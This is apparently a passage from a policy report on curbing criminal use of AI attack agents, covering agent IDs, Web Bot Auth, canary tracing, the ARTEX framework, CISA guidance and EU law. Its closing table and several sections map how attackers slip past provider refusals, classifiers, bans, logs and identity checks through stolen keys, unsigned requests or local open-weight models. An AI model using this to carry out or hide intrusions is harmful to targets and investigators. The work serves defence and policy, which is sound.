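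*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an identifier for each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one user's session. An identifier for a whole model would be of little use to an investigator, because millions of people may use the same model. If an instance creates subagents, their IDs can link back to it, so a company that received requests from forty subagents could see that they belonged to one operation.

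An attacker might alter an agent's ID on its way to the website, forge one in a provider's name or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections already protect against alteration, and digital signatures make forgery difficult. One proposal for tying an ID to the right agent is to build on standards that record where images and other content came from.

The 2025 proposals add "identity binding", which links an agent to a person or company. Chan and colleagues compare it to a car's number plate, which everyone can see while the owner's name is kept in a registry. A trusted intermediary could hold the name of the person or company and release it only to authorised parties. An agent might also carry certificates, for instance about the tools it can use or how much autonomy it has.

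Certificates can mislead, however. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that websites with a privacy certificate from the company TRUSTe were significantly less trustworthy than websites without one. Dubious businesses may have had more reason to seek the certificate, and TRUSTe often did not make the checks it claimed to. A badly run certificate scheme for agents could make an attacker look respectable.

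Chan's groups present these proposals as subjects for research and limited experiments, not as finished rules. An attacker would have no reason to give an agent an ID, so the effect on crime depends on how websites treat agents without one. Chan and colleagues would still let these agents in but suggest that sensitive services, such as those for financial transactions, limit how often they can make requests. Such limits would slow mass scanning but do little to stop an agent from trying a stolen password, which takes only one request.

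### How websites recognise automated visitors now

Since the 1990s, website owners have used a file named robots.txt to list the pages that automated visitors should not access, but programs can ignore it. Most programs also send a name with each request, but the name can be false. Chan and colleagues reported that CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to distinguish people from machines, were unreliable in early 2025. Models have become much more capable since then.

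Engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards, have been working on a stronger way to identify agents, called Web Bot Auth. The agent's operator publishes a digital key and signs each request with a matching secret key, and the website uses the published key to check the signature. OpenAI began signing the requests of ChatGPT's web-browsing agent in 2025.

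A valid signature shows that a request came from OpenAI's service, which makes the company harder to impersonate. It does not reveal who the user is or what their purpose is. If a signed agent starts copying thousands of profiles, the website's operator knows which company to contact, and that company can check its account records.

An agent on an attacker's own server can leave its requests unsigned. A website that blocked all unsigned requests would lose nearly all its human readers, because ordinary browsers don't sign their requests either. If the website required signatures only on an interface reserved for agents, an attacker would use the interface meant for people.

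### Privacy and competition

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that linking agents to named people could expose people to doxxing and hinder whistleblowing. An agent may also handle so much of someone's private business that a record of its actions would reveal much of that person's life.

Chan's groups reply that a website often needs to know only that a responsible person exists, not who it is, and that officials studying general trends could receive totals instead of individual records. These measures would reduce routine exposure of personal data, but the intermediary would still hold a database linking people to their agents. That database would be an obvious target for someone like the hacktivist who turned stolen records into a search service, and an authoritarian government could demand access to it.

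Certification also creates a competition problem. If important websites accept only agents from certified providers, people who run their own models may lose access to those sites. Chan and colleagues warn that approved providers might collect too much data or serve some languages badly, and users would have little choice but to accept it. They suggest a free, automatic certification service modelled on Let's Encrypt, the non-profit that gives websites certificates for encrypted connections. They also suggest requiring identifiers only for high-risk services, or considering them when deciding legal liability without excluding anyone.

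Free certification would help small developers, but attackers could obtain it just as easily. Criminals already use ordinary encryption certificates on phishing sites. Making a scheme easier to join makes its certificates weaker evidence that their holders are honest. Requiring certification only for services such as bank transfers seems a better compromise, since banks already have to check their customers' identities.

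### Tracing an agent without a register

*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a way to trace agents without registering them all in advance. An investigator plants a marker, called a canary, in text that a suspicious agent will read. If the agent uses a hosted model, the text also reaches the provider, which can search for the marker and find the account running the agent.

In tests on real agents, simple canaries made of particular words worked almost perfectly when the operator was not trying to avoid detection. To detect hostile operators' agents, the researchers built the canary into the meaning of the text so that it survived rewording. Filtering out or corrupting that text would also make the agent worse at its task.

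The method has better experimental support than the ID proposals, and it avoids a permanent public link between people and their agents. But it identifies only an account, which may belong to someone whose key was stolen. It can't work if the provider keeps no suitable records or if the agent runs on a local model. It also needs strict rules about who can request a search, because a government could otherwise plant canaries on its own websites to identify journalists whose agents read them.

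### Search tools, data brokers and hosts

An agent compiling a file on someone depends on services run by other companies. Search engines and paid databases can limit queries per account, and Chan and colleagues propose that providers of sensitive tools also require an agent identifier. These measures could hinder the search for sources even without help from the model provider. However, the dossier agent that Paleka and colleagues tested also used services that search leaked data, and those services have less reason to cooperate.

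Removing personal data at its source hinders searches by any model, and by people too. California runs a service that lets residents ask all registered data brokers at once to delete their details, and brokers have had to process these requests since August 2026. The service should make some home addresses harder to find, including for chatbots that would have taken them from a broker. But it covers only Californians, leaves out many public records and can't remove data from leaked databases.

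Code-hosting sites can delete attack frameworks, but usually only after people have copied them, as happened with ARTEX. It gained an estimated 1,500 to 2,000 GitHub stars, which work like bookmarks, within ten weeks of its release, so removal might have worked better in the first few days. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports 7,596 new control panels, but this count may be somewhat too high because researchers identified panels by internet address and could have counted one that moved more than once.

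Cloud companies can shut down a customer's server when they receive evidence of an attack. Chan and colleagues suggest also asking customers who run agents on a very large scale to show that they have suitable monitoring. This could affect attackers who rent hardware to run the largest open-weight models, but not those who run smaller models on their own machines. Because a few companies dominate cloud computing, close monitoring of their customers would amount to monitoring much of society. Acting on specific complaints is less intrusive, but it means the companies intervene later.

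### What defenders can do

Defenders do not need to know which model or framework an attacker uses. On 30 October 2026, Google and its security business Mandiant published guidance on countering machine-speed intrusions that use ARTEX and similar frameworks. They wrote it in response to recent, highly automated break-ins, and it focuses on remediation, broadly meaning fixing weaknesses and repairing the damage from an attack.

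A month later, the US cybersecurity agency recommended that guidance in a short alert of its own, CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026). Its main recommendations correspond closely to the stages of an intrusion:

- Against reconnaissance and first access, organisations should connect fewer systems to the internet, install security updates promptly and use login methods that resist phishing.
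- To limit lateral movement, they should divide the network into separate parts and give each account only the permissions it needs.
- To detect exfiltration, they should look for unusual outgoing traffic, as well as bursts of activity and disabled security tools.
- To investigate afterwards, they should keep logs on a separate system that is protected from tampering.

Most of this advice is long-standing, because attack frameworks exploit familiar weaknesses. The alert does not measure how much each step helps against agents. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, which supports the general approach.

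Updating quickly will also become harder as AI finds more flaws. The Record reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the British NCSC's chief technology officer, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", in which many updates arrive in a short time. Removing a forgotten system from the internet may then be easier than keeping it up to date.

Zorz (2026), in *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*, describes a stronger version of this idea from Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems. Skilled attackers used to be scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, so everyone else mostly faced crude automatic scans. Agents make it practical to study an ordinary company's old websites and custom software closely. Roth therefore argues for "defensive minimalism", leaving exposed only what people need for their work.

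The argument resembles the one about practical obscurity for individuals, and it probably holds best for organisations with many forgotten systems. A hospital or a shop can't remove everything an attacker might reach, so it also needs to notice intrusions and respond in time. Agents that use standard tools may still be detectable, since Dekel and Fakterman found that they left distinct traces.

Roth points out that an alert may arrive within seconds, but the decision to take an important system offline may take an hour. That is a third of a three-hour intrusion, and some intrusions now go from first access to data theft in minutes. CISA advises organisations to decide in advance who can isolate a system and to rehearse doing so. This costs much less than new security software and also helps against human attackers.

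### What the law requires of framework makers

Under the European Union's AI Act, the main duties concerning cyber-offence risk fall on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, not on makers of agent frameworks. Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Publishing the weights does not exempt such a model.

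The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with these duties. It lists four systemic risks that signatories must assess, one of which is cyber offence, including making attacks much easier for less skilled people and automating the discovery or use of software flaws. Signatories are also supposed to test models when they are connected to suitable tools and surrounding software. The law therefore takes some account of what a framework adds to a model, but it does so through the model provider's tests.

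ARTEX has no model of its own, so its maker does not have a model provider's duties. Combined with a model, it may count as an "AI system". The Act mostly exempts free, open-source systems unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to its transparency rules. High-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, need automatic logs and human oversight, but penetration testing is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. A paid edition of ARTEX would probably lose the open-source exemption but gain few new duties.

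The transparency rules require some systems to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. The rules could apply to an agent that talks to a company's employees, but are unlikely to cover one that tries passwords without talking to anyone. *IDs for AI Systems* also points out that such a notice need not identify the particular AI system.

Criminal law can apply more directly to framework makers. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to punish people who intentionally supply a program designed mainly for certain cyberattacks, if they intend others to commit those offences with it. A prosecutor would need evidence of the maker's purpose, because the directive is not aimed at honest makers of penetration-testing software. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, most of which applies from December 2027, makes producers of commercial software responsible for the security of their products. It could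 require a framework maker to fix a flaw that endangers users, but not to stop users from attacking others.

None of these laws clearly requires a framework maker to check that a target's owner has consented, store logs independently or cap the number of subagents. Legislators could require these controls of companies that host attack frameworks, where they could be enforced. Applying the same rule to open-source code would burden honest developers, while attackers could remove the controls from their copies.

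### Three ways to run the same agent

Martin reports that Britain's NCSC attributes the falling cost of attacks largely to attack frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The table compares these two ways of getting access to a model with opening an account in the attacker's own name. It assumes that the attacker runs the framework on a machine they control.

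| Control | Hosted model, attacker's own account | Hosted model, stolen key | Local open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's refusals, classifiers and bans | Can block requests and close the account | Can block requests, but a ban also cuts off the victim | No provider to apply them, and the attacker can retrain the model |
| Identity checks and verified access | Can reveal the attacker or limit what the model will do | Identify the key's owner, whose privileges the thief may inherit | None |
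| Permission prompts, sandbox and network limits | Under the attacker's control | Under the attacker's control | Under the attacker's control |
| Proof of the target owner's consent | Works only if the provider enforces it | Works only if the provider enforces it | The attacker can remove it |
| Logs and canaries | Can lead to the attacker's account | Lead first to the key's owner | No provider's records to search |
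| Caps on speed and spending | The provider can enforce them | The provider can enforce them, and a sudden rise in use may reveal the theft | Only the hardware sets a limit |
| Signed requests to websites | Absent, because the attacker's framework sends the requests | Absent | Absent |
| Limits at search services and data brokers | Can hinder a personal-data search | Can hinder a personal-data search | Can hinder a personal-data search |
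| Action by a cloud host | Can shut down a rented attack server | Can shut down a rented attack server | Can shut down a rented server, but not the attacker's own machine |
| Updates, restricted access and fast response by the target | Can stop or limit the intrusion | Can stop or limit the intrusion | Can stop or limit the intrusion |
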